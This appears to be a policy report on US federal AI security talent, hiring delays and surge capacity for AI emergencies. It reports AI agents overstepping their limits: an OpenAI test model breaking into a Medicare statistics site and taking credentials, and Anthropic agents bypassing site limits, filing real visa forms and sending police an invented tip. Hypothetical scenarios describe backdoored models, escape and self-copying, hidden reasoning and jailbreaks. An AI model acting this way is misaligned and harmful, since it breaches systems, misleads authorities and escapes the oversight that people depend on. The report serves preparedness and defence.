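# Federal AI security talent shortages, hiring limits and surge capacity for national security crises

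## AI security work and the rules of federal hiring

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and failure. Broader definitions also include protecting the public from AI systems that malfunction or are obtained by people who would misuse them. In an emergency, the United States government would need people with these skills within days, for example to find out why a model that helps run the power grid is malfunctioning. Its ordinary process for filling a civilian job takes months, with an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to figures from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) reported by MeriTalk. OPM is the agency that sets federal hiring rules.

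In November 2025, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues argued in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the government had too few AI security specialists of its own and could not bring in outsiders fast enough. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Seven months later, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which, among other things, directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government.

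### What counts as AI security

The IAPS report and NSPM-11 differ on what the work includes. The White House defines AI security as protective measures that "ensure the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems", which are the traditional aims of computer security. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot get restricted material, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which a thief could copy. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model or its data, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The definition covers chips, data centres, training data, models and finished applications.

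O'Brien and colleagues define AI security talent as people with the technical expertise to identify, mitigate and respond to AI-related risks that threaten national security. The risk may come from an enemy, or from an accident such as a model pursuing goals that its developers never intended. Because this definition is based on the danger, it covers cases in which the AI system itself is intact. For example, someone might use prompts to get around a commercial model's safety rules and then use the model to design a pathogen. On the White House's definition, the model's security has arguably held, because nobody has stolen it, altered its weights or knocked it offline. The IAPS report includes the same event among seven example crises that would require AI security specialists.

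The White House memorandum separately defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from degraded performance, or lost or leaked data, in AI systems. The cause may be intentional or unintentional, so malfunctions count as well as attacks. But the definition is about damage to an AI system, so it fits poorly when the wrong person uses a system that works well. The phrase appears only in the memorandum's list of definitions, not in its orders. The order for a reserve uses a looser phrase, "AI national security issues", which the memorandum does not define.

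The NICE Framework, a federal catalogue of cybersecurity jobs and skills, comes closer to the IAPS usage. It treats AI security as a separate competency. In version 2.0.0, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes online, this competency covers securing AI against cyberattack, keeping it contained, and countering threats from AI systems or users with malicious intent. In March 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology gave the framework's competencies only titles, identifiers and descriptions. In version 2.1.0, it revised the AI security description and added a list of the knowledge and skills involved, which managers need when writing job descriptions for this work.

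The broad meaning is more useful for planning a response. Responders may not know for some time whether they face an accident, an attack or misuse, and the government has to send them before it finds out.

### Specialists, analysts and engineers

Cybersecurity analysts usually look for evidence in networks and software, such as a stolen password, malware or traffic to an odd address. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which that evidence is missing. Several regional grid operators have installed an AI system that watches for cyberattacks. Power flows start to fluctuate, but the system keeps reporting that all is clear and no longer flags a kind of probe it used to catch. The cybersecurity team finds no active breach or malware. Suspicion falls on the model itself, which may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers. Someone must reverse-engineer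 the model and find that trigger while the grid keeps running, a task that even a very good network analyst may never have done.

An engineer who deploys AI picks a model, connects it to an agency's data and keeps it working for its users. The job draws on some of the same knowledge as an AI security specialist's, but the daily work is making a system useful, and few deployment projects require proving that a model is concealing something.

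Hiring policy can easily blur AI security work with AI adoption. In a part of NSPM-11 headed "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", the White House directed agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit "technical AI talent". An agency could comply by hiring only deployment engineers. The IAPS report's interviewees described a strong pool of federal cyber staff but relatively few people who know both cybersecurity and AI.

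### How an agency fills a vacancy

Federal law divides civilian employees into the competitive service, the excepted service and the Senior Executive Service. The competitive service is the largest, with about 1.2 million people in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). It dates to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which Congress passed to replace jobs for political friends with open competition on merit. Much of the procedure that now looks slow exists for that reason. OPM sets the standards and runs USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, while each agency conducts its own competitions under powers OPM delegates. The standard pay scale, the General Schedule (GS), has 15 grades, GS-1 to GS-15, with ten steps in each.

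OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap* breaks a competitive hire into steps and suggests a maximum number of calendar days for each, for a total of 80.

| Step | Who does it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the need, request the hire, review the position description | Manager, with human resources | 3 |
| Analyse the job and choose an assessment | Manager and human resources | 5 |
| Write and post the public announcement | Human resources | 2 |
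| Receive applications | Human resources | 10 |
| Check, rate and rank applicants | Human resources | 15 |
| Send the list of eligible candidates to the manager | Human resources | 1 |
| Interview, check references, select | Manager | 15 |
| Make a tentative offer | Human resources and security office | 3 |
| Start the background investigation | Human resources and security office | 10 |
| Make the official offer | Human resources | 2 |
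| Complete entry forms and start work | Human resources | 14 |

The position description lists the duties, and the job analysis identifies the skills they require. Agencies can often reuse an old analysis for a familiar job, but the Congressional Research Service explains that a job unlike any other in the agency needs a new one. Many AI security jobs would presumably need a new analysis. The law then requires public notice, which agencies give through USAJOBS.

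Once applications close, human resources staff check that applicants are qualified and eligible, which in most cases means being a US citizen. Many agencies used to rank people by questionnaires in which applicants scored their own abilities. In May 2025 the administration told agencies to stop using these for ranking and to include at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. Agencies must also now use the "rule of many", under which they set a passing score that leaves the hiring manager with enough candidates. These changes should improve hiring for AI security, provided that someone at the agency can write the test and judge the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to do so.

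The manager interviews and selects candidates, but the first offer is only tentative. According to DoD Civilian Careers, the Pentagon's recruitment site, the offer depends on any security clearance the job requires and on checks of details such as the applicant's education. A clearance is permission to see classified information, and only some posts need one. The other kind of vetting, a suitability check, establishes whether a person's record makes them fit for the federal job, and its depth depends on the harm that someone in the post could do.

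The 80-day figure can understate the wait for specialists who need a clearance before they start work. OPM allows ten days to start the background investigation, but the figure does not include a long wait for the result, which may add months.

OPM's current online model has 14 steps totaling 81 days, according to *Enter on Duty*, but OPM cautions in its *Hiring Process Analysis Tool* that an agency may have more steps, fewer, or a different order. The target of an 80-day average was still in place in August 2026, when OPM urged agencies to use more AI in hiring, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*. Comparisons of "time-to-hire" need care because the end point varies. OPM's model runs to the first day at work, whereas O'Brien and colleagues define the term as the time from a candidate's application or identification to the offer.

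An agency needs permission to hire before it can begin the hiring process. President Trump froze federal civilian hiring in January 2025, with exceptions that included national security and public safety, and extended the freeze twice, the second time to 15 October 2025. On that date, according to the Congressional Research Service, he ordered each agency to set up a strategic hiring committee to approve every vacancy it creates or fills. An AI security post might well have qualified for an exception to the freeze, but someone would still have had to justify it.

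The excepted service consists of jobs that Congress, the President or OPM has exempted from competitive hiring procedures. An agency needs a hiring authority, meaning a law or regulation that permits it to appoint someone by a particular route, and several such authorities allow appointments to the excepted service. They can make hiring much faster. OPM's *Excepted Service Hiring Authorities* (2020) notes that these appointments generally need no public notice, so an agency can go straight to people it has already identified. OPM also found that agencies were not using all of this freedom. Under one group of authorities, Schedule A, agencies are mostly supposed to write their own qualification standards or adapt OPM's to the job, but they were applying OPM's standards unchanged.

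### Permanent staff, fixed-term staff and people on call

Nearly all of these hiring rules exist to fill jobs that someone will work every working day. A permanent employee usually starts on what OPM's *Competitive Hiring* calls a career-conditional appointment, with a year's probation and full career status after three years of service. A fixed-term employee also works every day but leaves on a set date. OPM calls the appointment "temporary" if it will last no more than a year and "term" if it will last longer, up to four years.

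The US Tech Force, a recruitment programme the administration announced in late 2025, hires people for fixed terms. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in an interview reported in WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026) that its goal is about 1,000 engineers who will each spend two years in government. The first engineers started work in May 2026.

Reservists are recruited, vetted and trained in advance, but they keep other jobs and serve the government only when it calls. O'Brien and colleagues envision them serving for days, weeks or perhaps a few months at a time. Reservists and contractors on standby are both sources of surge capacity, the ability to bring extra qualified people into government service within days or weeks and release them afterwards.

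A programme like the Tech Force may be useful, but it does not supply this. Its engineers already have full-time government work when a crisis starts, and they may be gone after two years. Reservists would still have to go through the assessment, investigation and clearance listed in the table, but the aim is to finish these checks before a crisis.

O'Brien and colleagues give four reasons for planning this kind of service separately from permanent hiring. First, they argue that federal budgets could not cover competitive salaries for hundreds of permanent specialists, and that legal limits on pay would probably rule them out anyway. Second, they argue that AI expertise goes out of date quickly, and that the people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government, close to the newest systems. Third, an agency that relies on permanent posts has to guess years ahead which specialists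 it will need. The IAPS report distinguishes eight kinds, from people who trace contaminated training data to people who can roll back or shut down a running system. Fourth, a well-prepared surge could avoid the delays and rigidity of permanent recruitment.

Of these reasons, cost and up-to-date knowledge are stronger than speed. They explain why the government might never have enough of the right people on its permanent staff, however well it recruited. Reservists can start sooner than permanent staff hired after a crisis begins, but not sooner than permanent staff already in place. Their speed also depends heavily on preparation before the crisis, because hiring through the fast-track authorities that the IAPS report examines still routinely takes three to six months.

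O'Brien and colleagues call permanent capacity important and do not offer surge capacity as a substitute for permanent staff. They say research is urgently needed on ways to employ more people to prevent AI risks. Their interviews also indicated that managing projects and leading teams is hard for people brought in for a short time. A reservist who arrives on the second day of a crisis needs a permanent employee to explain the system, arrange access to it and get a decision from the agency's leadership.

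## What responders would have to do in an AI emergency

Few AI emergencies have happened yet, so planners have to start from hypothetical scenarios. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues asked whether the federal government could detect and respond to three kinds of threat: a powerful system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite that paper, wrote seven scenarios and described what AI security specialists would do in each and which skills they would need.

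In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unrequested actions on government websites. These incidents were much milder than the scenarios, but they show who notices a problem, who hears about it and who fixes it.

### Seven invented crises

| Field | What happens | What AI specialists would do |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A company releases a model that infers secrets about US spy satellites, such as gaps in their coverage, from unclassified sources | Work out what the model revealed and to whom, help the company remove the material, check other models |
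| Defence | A classified Pentagon system raises dubious threat alerts, skips a required check by human analysts and hides its reasoning | Find out whether bad data, tampering or a change in the model caused this, and restore human oversight |
| Cyber | A foreign state triggers a backdoor in an AI system that critical infrastructure depends on | Find the backdoor, design a human override, look for similar backdoors elsewhere |
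| Cyber | An espionage agent built by US intelligence escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet | Find ways to recognise the copies, help cut off their computing power and money, explain the escape |
| Chemical or biological | Hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design and put them online | Judge how dangerous the release is, choose countermeasures, help other companies protect their models |
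| Chemical or biological | An attacker gets around a commercial model's safety rules and uses it to create and release a pathogen | Establish whether AI played a part, trace which models, strengthen their safeguards |
| Chemical or biological | A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic compound and tries to recruit people online to put it in a reservoir | Shut the agent down, look for related agents and other plots, advise police and hazardous-materials teams |

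O'Brien and colleagues asked AI security practitioners to suggest crises that would need both the government and specialised AI skills. They kept suggestions that were plausible within two to five years, clearly fell under federal jurisdiction or affected national security, and would allow AI specialists under government coordination to add substantially to what existing crisis teams can do. Experts then reviewed the drafts over several rounds. O'Brien and colleagues do not think the seven crises are all equally likely, but they assign no probabilities.

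The team kept only crises in which extra AI specialists would help, which excludes any that existing cyber teams could handle alone or that nobody could handle. The scenarios therefore cannot show how often extra specialists would make the difference. They are better evidence of what the work might involve.

The cases also vary in urgency. O'Brien and colleagues say the satellite leak might not require anyone to work overnight, although the secrets remain exposed as long as it lasts. The escaped espionage agent is much more urgent because it is copying itself and looking for more computers to run on.

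### Eight kinds of specialist

In all of these crises, responders have to find out what has gone wrong, judge what the system or its users might do next, contain the damage and repair the cause. Few people could do all of this for every kind of AI system. O'Brien and colleagues divide the specialists into eight categories:

- Foundational research and safety engineering: working out why a model behaves as it does, and how to control it.
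- Model evaluation and red-teaming: testing what a model can do, attacking it to find its weaknesses, and carrying out the first forensic analysis.
- Multi-agent interactions and safety: studying what happens when several models deal with each other, and preventing them from colluding or setting off a spiral of reactions.
- Engineering, hardware and monitoring: adjusting a model, tracking its use of computing power, and rolling it back or shutting it down.
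- Adversarial defence: protecting a system during an attack, securing its weights, and removing backdoors or the effects of poisoned data.
- Application-layer security: blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), and securing the connections between the model and other software.
- Data integrity and forensics: tracing contaminated data, finding sensitive information in training data, and checking where data came from.
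- Systems safety and risk governance: comparing a model's security controls with federal and international standards.

Each scenario has a list of the categories of experts it would need. Model evaluators appear on all seven lists and foundational researchers on six. That seems right, because nearly every response starts with finding out what the model is doing and why. Four other categories appear on four lists each, and governance specialists appear only on the list for the pathogen scenario.

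None of the lists includes application-layer security, even though the pathogen scenario starts with a jailbreak. This may be an oversight, or the team may have expected other specialists to cover it. Either way, an agency that used the lists as a recruitment plan would hire nobody whose main job is stopping jailbreaks.

The specialists would work in larger teams with people such as biologists, network defenders, police and experts in how federal agencies coordinate in a crisis. The few people who know both AI and another relevant field well would matter partly because they could translate between colleagues. A biologist and a machine-learning researcher may each know half of the answer, but a crisis could easily be over before they learn to understand each other.

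### A suspected backdoor in the power grid's defences

The power-grid scenario describes the responders' work most fully. In it, the grid operators' shared AI defence system has stopped reporting some of the probes it used to catch. A week earlier, a foreign state known for its cyberweapons invaded a US ally. The operators suspect that this state planted a backdoor in the model and has now triggered it.

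Turning the system off would force each operator back to its own older system. The operators would lose automated detection and the ability to coordinate across regions just when someone may be attacking the grid. But if responders leave the model on, it may be helping the attacker by hiding what is happening.

Either mistake could be very harmful. O'Brien and colleagues cite the February 2021 winter storm, when damage to the energy grid caused more than 200 deaths and cost tens of billions of dollars, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

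O'Brien and colleagues give the order of the work but no timetable, so any division into hours and weeks is an estimate. In the first hours, specialists would probably secure the system's logs before newer records overwrite them. They would also start ruling out simpler causes, including insider sabotage. Data forensics experts would do most of this, alongside grid engineers. Human analysts would have to start watching for the probes that the model no longer reports.

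Over the next few days, model evaluators and specialists in adversarial defence would study the model's decisions for signs of manipulation. They could, for example, feed recordings of probes the model used to catch into an isolated copy, then change one detail at a time to see when the copy stops reporting them.

Others would trace the supply chain to find out who built the model, which data they used, who installed it, and where someone could have tampered with it. A third team would write detection signatures, which are patterns that other infrastructure companies can look for in their own systems. For the rest of the country, this may be the most urgent task.

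After that, the work could take weeks. Researchers would use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to map what the backdoor does and what triggers it, but they might not find all of it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that standard safety training could fail to remove backdoors the researchers had planted in language models. So the responders in the scenario also design a secure human override and a kill switch, and they plan with the grid operators and the developers to replace the whole system without cutting power.

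Some of this work does not have to wait for an emergency. The operators could build and test the override, the kill switch and a good manual fallback before they rely on the model. This would make it much easier to choose between leaving the model on and turning it off. It is ordinary engineering that permanent staff could do or require, which supports the view that the government should put prevention first. But nobody can find an unknown trigger in a particular model until there is a reason to suspect that model.

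The Pentagon scenario calls for the same six categories of specialist, but its cause is accidental. A threat-monitoring system raises the alert level for two task forces in the Indo-Pacific. When operators question it, it supports its warning with forged satellite data and deepfake voice recordings. The specialists discover that months of learning from live data have changed the model's weights, so it now treats minor exercises as preparations for a major attack. Here too, overriding the system carries a risk, since the warning might have been correct.

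### The Medicare breach and the visa forms

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into non-public parts of a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics there, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

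Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time, and Services Australia did not notice it. OpenAI found it by 12 August while searching billions of old test and training runs. It had begun the search because of a July breach in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

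OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. It blamed the delay on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). Even then, it sent the warning to a mailbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* (2026) reports.

The agency's cyber team found the email on the afternoon of 11 September and began checking the claim after the weekend, on the 14th. Penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses, helped it confirm the vulnerability on the 15th. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

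Services Australia worked to fix the vulnerability and harden its systems, and OpenAI supplied technical information. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. The responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026). OpenAI also blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, expanded its monitoring and paused tool-use training for its most capable models.

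More AI specialists in the Australian government would not have shortened this delay by much. Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and about four more before it told anyone in Australia. Services Australia then took five days to find the email and confirm the problem. Better monitoring of the website might have saved far more time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

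The American case was less serious. During testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department did not process them because all were incomplete, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* (2026). Reports disagree on when this happened. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, places the applications between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from a partisan outlet, cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026.

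The developer again found the problem itself. In July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its tests, and in late September it discovered a group of incidents involving government and other systems. It told the White House on 9 October, according to an official statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (2026), and notified each agency involved. PJ Media dates the first contact with officials a day earlier.

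Anthropic's public report does not name the State Department. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the report does describe a research model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. At least some of the visa forms may have come about this way.

Nobody had hacked the State Department, so Anthropic mainly had to fix its own testing. The company cut off internet access in its internal evaluations, dropped some tests and moved others offline, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026).

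Anthropic also disclosed at the same time that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide on 18 July. A spam filter caught the tip before investigators saw it, but the police learned its source only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

So the developers' own staff did much of the work that O'Brien and colleagues give to government specialists. They found the incidents, reconstructed them from logs, looked for other cases and changed how they tested their models. A government team would have found this hard to do because the companies held the records, and there were a great many of them. In a related review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude examine the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged.

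This is a fair argument for putting prompt reporting ahead of a large reserve of responders. But these cases were easy in important ways. The activity was over by the time anyone found it, it did little harm, and the developers were willing to help. In the grid scenario, the attack may still be under way, and someone may have tampered with the model during its development. In the espionage scenario, the developer is the government.

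Governments also need people who can check what a company tells them. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a public statement later that month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its passwords.

### Who would be in charge

The federal division of labour for serious cyber incidents dates from Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016. It gave the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, the lead in investigating the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security took the lead in helping victims protect and restore their systems, which is now CISA's job. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would coordinate intelligence, and the agencies would form a joint coordination group for the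 most significant incidents. The National Security Agency (NSA) defends the government's most sensitive networks and has its own AI Security Center.

An AI emergency would bring in even more agencies. Government experts told O'Brien and colleagues that a task force on the grid backdoor would probably include the FBI, CISA, intelligence officials, the Energy Department, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the bodies that oversee the grid. It would also include the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026.

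CAISI would be a natural choice to examine the model, but it is a small testing centre, not an emergency service. Its place in the chain of command is also unclear. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

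CNA reported that the force set up three committees at its first meeting, on 15 October. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's job includes developing a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If this works, it should prevent a repeat of the unread email in Australia.

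That does not make the force an emergency command. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and its 120-day term ends in February 2027 unless Trump extends it. It is mainly supposed to produce recommendations for the president. None of its four leaders runs CISA or the FBI, the agencies with the most obvious roles in a response.

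However, on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the force told companies that they must disclose incidents at once, cooperate with the authorities, repair the harm and prevent it from happening again. It called this process "not optional" but named no penalty for ignoring it, according to PJ Media. Clayton later said that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement. The Justice Department's own new task force includes the FBI and is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

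The administration expects developers to do much of the repair work. Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. But Kupor does not want the government to rely on the companies' assurances. MeriTalk reported that he suggested in a CNBC interview that outside auditors could examine companies' safety work while officials keep the ability to check it themselves.

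By early December, AI companies had promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors before the end of the year. They also wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These arrangements might catch problems earlier, but they do not specify which federal official would take charge if one of the seven scenarios occurred.

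### Access, computing power and legal authority

Even the best specialists can do little without access to the system. In the grid case, they would need the operators' logs, a copy of the model with its weights, and the developer's training records. They would also need a safe place to run the copy, on machines with no network connection to the grid. A large model would require a lot of computing power.

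Judging by Anthropic's review, reading the logs also takes computing power. Responders would probably need an AI model to help them read the logs, and it should be a different model from the one they are investigating.

A cooperative company can volunteer some help. OpenAI, for example, offered to brief Services Australia's security teams and give them supporting evidence. When a company refuses or cannot act quickly enough, the government needs legal powers. In the satellite scenario, the Pentagon obtains legal orders to shut down access to the model before the specialists start work with the company. The escaped espionage agent is harder to deal with because it is looking for computing power in Europe, Russia and China, where an American court order may have little force.

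Legal powers can also depend on the cause of the crisis. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the president can declare a grid security emergency, after which the energy secretary can order emergency measures to protect the grid. The definition covers malicious electronic acts, physical attacks and geomagnetic storms. A foreign state's backdoor would very likely qualify, but an AI system that was simply malfunctioning might not, and responders may not know in the first days which of these is the cause.

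CISA has rehearsed part of such a response. In June 2024, it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, in which more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies talked through a simulated case. It held a second exercise that September and used the lessons from both in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). The playbook mainly covers how companies and the government can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities.

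Information sharing was a sensible focus, given what happened with OpenAI and Services Australia two years later. But a tabletop exercise is a discussion, so it cannot show whether, within the first few days, a specialist from outside government could get permission to open the logs, a secure computer to read them on and a copy of the model to test.

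## How many AI security specialists the government has

Nobody knows how many federal employees could do AI security work. O'Brien and colleagues found in interviews that the government has no comprehensive database of AI security professionals with clearances, and that agencies often don't know what technical skills other agencies have. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OPM to estimate how many federal employees hold AI-related positions, and OPM has since published guidance on classifying and hiring AI staff. But even a perfect count of AI employees would not separate the few who can analyze the inner workings of a faulty model from the many who install and run AI tools.

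### The Pentagon's unfinished count

The Defense Department has been trying to count its AI workforce for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce or which positions needed AI skills.

To count a workforce, the Pentagon usually defines its work roles, then adds a code for each role to its personnel data so that officials can search for the people in that role. By December 2023 it had defined the AI roles and listed some occupations whose members do AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not made anyone responsible for the coding or set a date for finishing it. The list of occupations is a poor substitute for the codes, because a computer scientist may do work unrelated to AI, such as maintaining a payroll database.

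The Pentagon responded in August 2024 with a plan to code the roles by September 2026 and finish identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027, although it said it needed more money to do so. It also brought its personnel plan closer to its overall strategy. In September 2025, GAO still listed two of its three recommendations as open and the third as partially addressed, and the Pentagon had sent no update. The coding deadline has passed, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Even if the rest of the plan stays on schedule, a usable count will come more than three years after the audit.

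The Pentagon may well have more specialists than it can identify. A 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which O'Brien and colleagues cite, found AI talent in both the armed forces and the civilian workforce. The department had trouble using these people because its parts organised their staff in different ways.

### How agency inventories would work

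O'Brien and colleagues want every agency to draw up an inventory of its AI security staff and send it to OPM. The inventory would record each person's technical skills, clearances, relevant training and any second field, such as biology, and list the roles that AI specialists would fill in a crisis. If all agencies used the same eight categories of specialist, an official could search across government for someone with a particular combination of qualifications, such as the ability to remove backdoors and a Top Secret clearance.

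Agencies could do this within months and without a new law, according to the IAPS report. That may be optimistic for the largest departments, given the Pentagon's experience, but a small agency could probably manage it with a spreadsheet and a few weeks of interviews. Judging who qualifies is harder, because an agency with no AI security specialists may not be able to tell whether an employee who claims the skill has it. The intelligence agencies might also refuse to put names on a shared list, because it would be valuable to a foreign spy.

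An inventory of specialists is worth doing first. Without one, OPM cannot sensibly decide how large a reserve should be or which skills to recruit, and people who would rather spend the money on permanent staff cannot show which posts are missing. An inventory would not add specialists or show whether managers could spare the existing ones in an emergency.

### What interviews can establish

Until agencies produce inventories, much of the evidence comes from interviews that O'Brien and colleagues conducted with current and former officials and outside experts. They also used public documents, but acknowledge that only the government can fully assess its own gaps.

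Several of the more specific findings each come from a single interviewee. One called CAISI the government's leading group for assessing AI, one said the cyber agencies badly lacked managers for projects combining AI and cybersecurity, and one said understaffing was less acute at the national laboratories. They may be right, but another official might have given a different account.

The interviews could also make the shortage look worse than it is. Officials on secret programmes can say little about their colleagues, and managers who want a bigger budget have a reason to stress how few staff they have. The findings date from November 2025, and staffing has changed a lot since. Interviews are better evidence of why agencies struggle to find specialists than of how many they employ.

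### CAISI

The most recent specific figure for CAISI's staff is from late 2025, when it had slightly over 20, including technical experts in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the UK AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff as well as policy and operations teams, so the comparison suggests that CAISI was still small but does not give its exact size. CAISI publicly sought more AI experts in March 2026 (Smith, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, 2026). The Associated Press has also reported departures from CAISI (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

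These few people are already busy testing AI models, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If CAISI sent ten people to investigate a backdoor in the power grid, it would probably have to stop much of its testing, perhaps just when other agencies wanted to know whether similar models were safe.

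CAISI's budget explains much of this. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings its yearly total to about $15 million. The British institute receives £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's budget without the loan and almost six times its budget with it. Published comparisons differ depending on whether they count the loan.

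The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in May 2026 that a limited version of CAISI able to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one $84 million. IFP put the cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, including overhead. At that rate, the $10 million from Congress would pay for about 28 specialists if CAISI bought no additional computing power and hired no contractors.

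NIST (2024), CAISI's parent agency, requested 44 new positions and $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards in fiscal year 2025. NIST (2026) told its advisers that the government wants to raise CAISI's own budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027. That would cover IFP's limited version, but the request predates the models whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in the spring of 2026.

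CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns four days into the job, after realising he was a former Anthropic researcher, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. This could also make it harder to recruit other specialists from AI companies, who now have to wonder whether the White House will object to their old employer.

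Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said his appointment was interim from the start, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was doing the job alongside his own.

Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd raised the reports of a halt with two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's model released on 16 June, so the halt either began later that month or was not total. CAISI staff can still test models, but outside researchers cannot check unpublished findings. Specialists who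 want a public record of their work may also be less willing to join.

The two officials the senator wrote to, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, have since gained more influence over CAISI. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross was then national cyber director. In October, CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. Those three could be most of the leadership of such a small staff. Kratsios's office is also small, with an estimated 33 positions in fiscal year 2026 and a budget of $8 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

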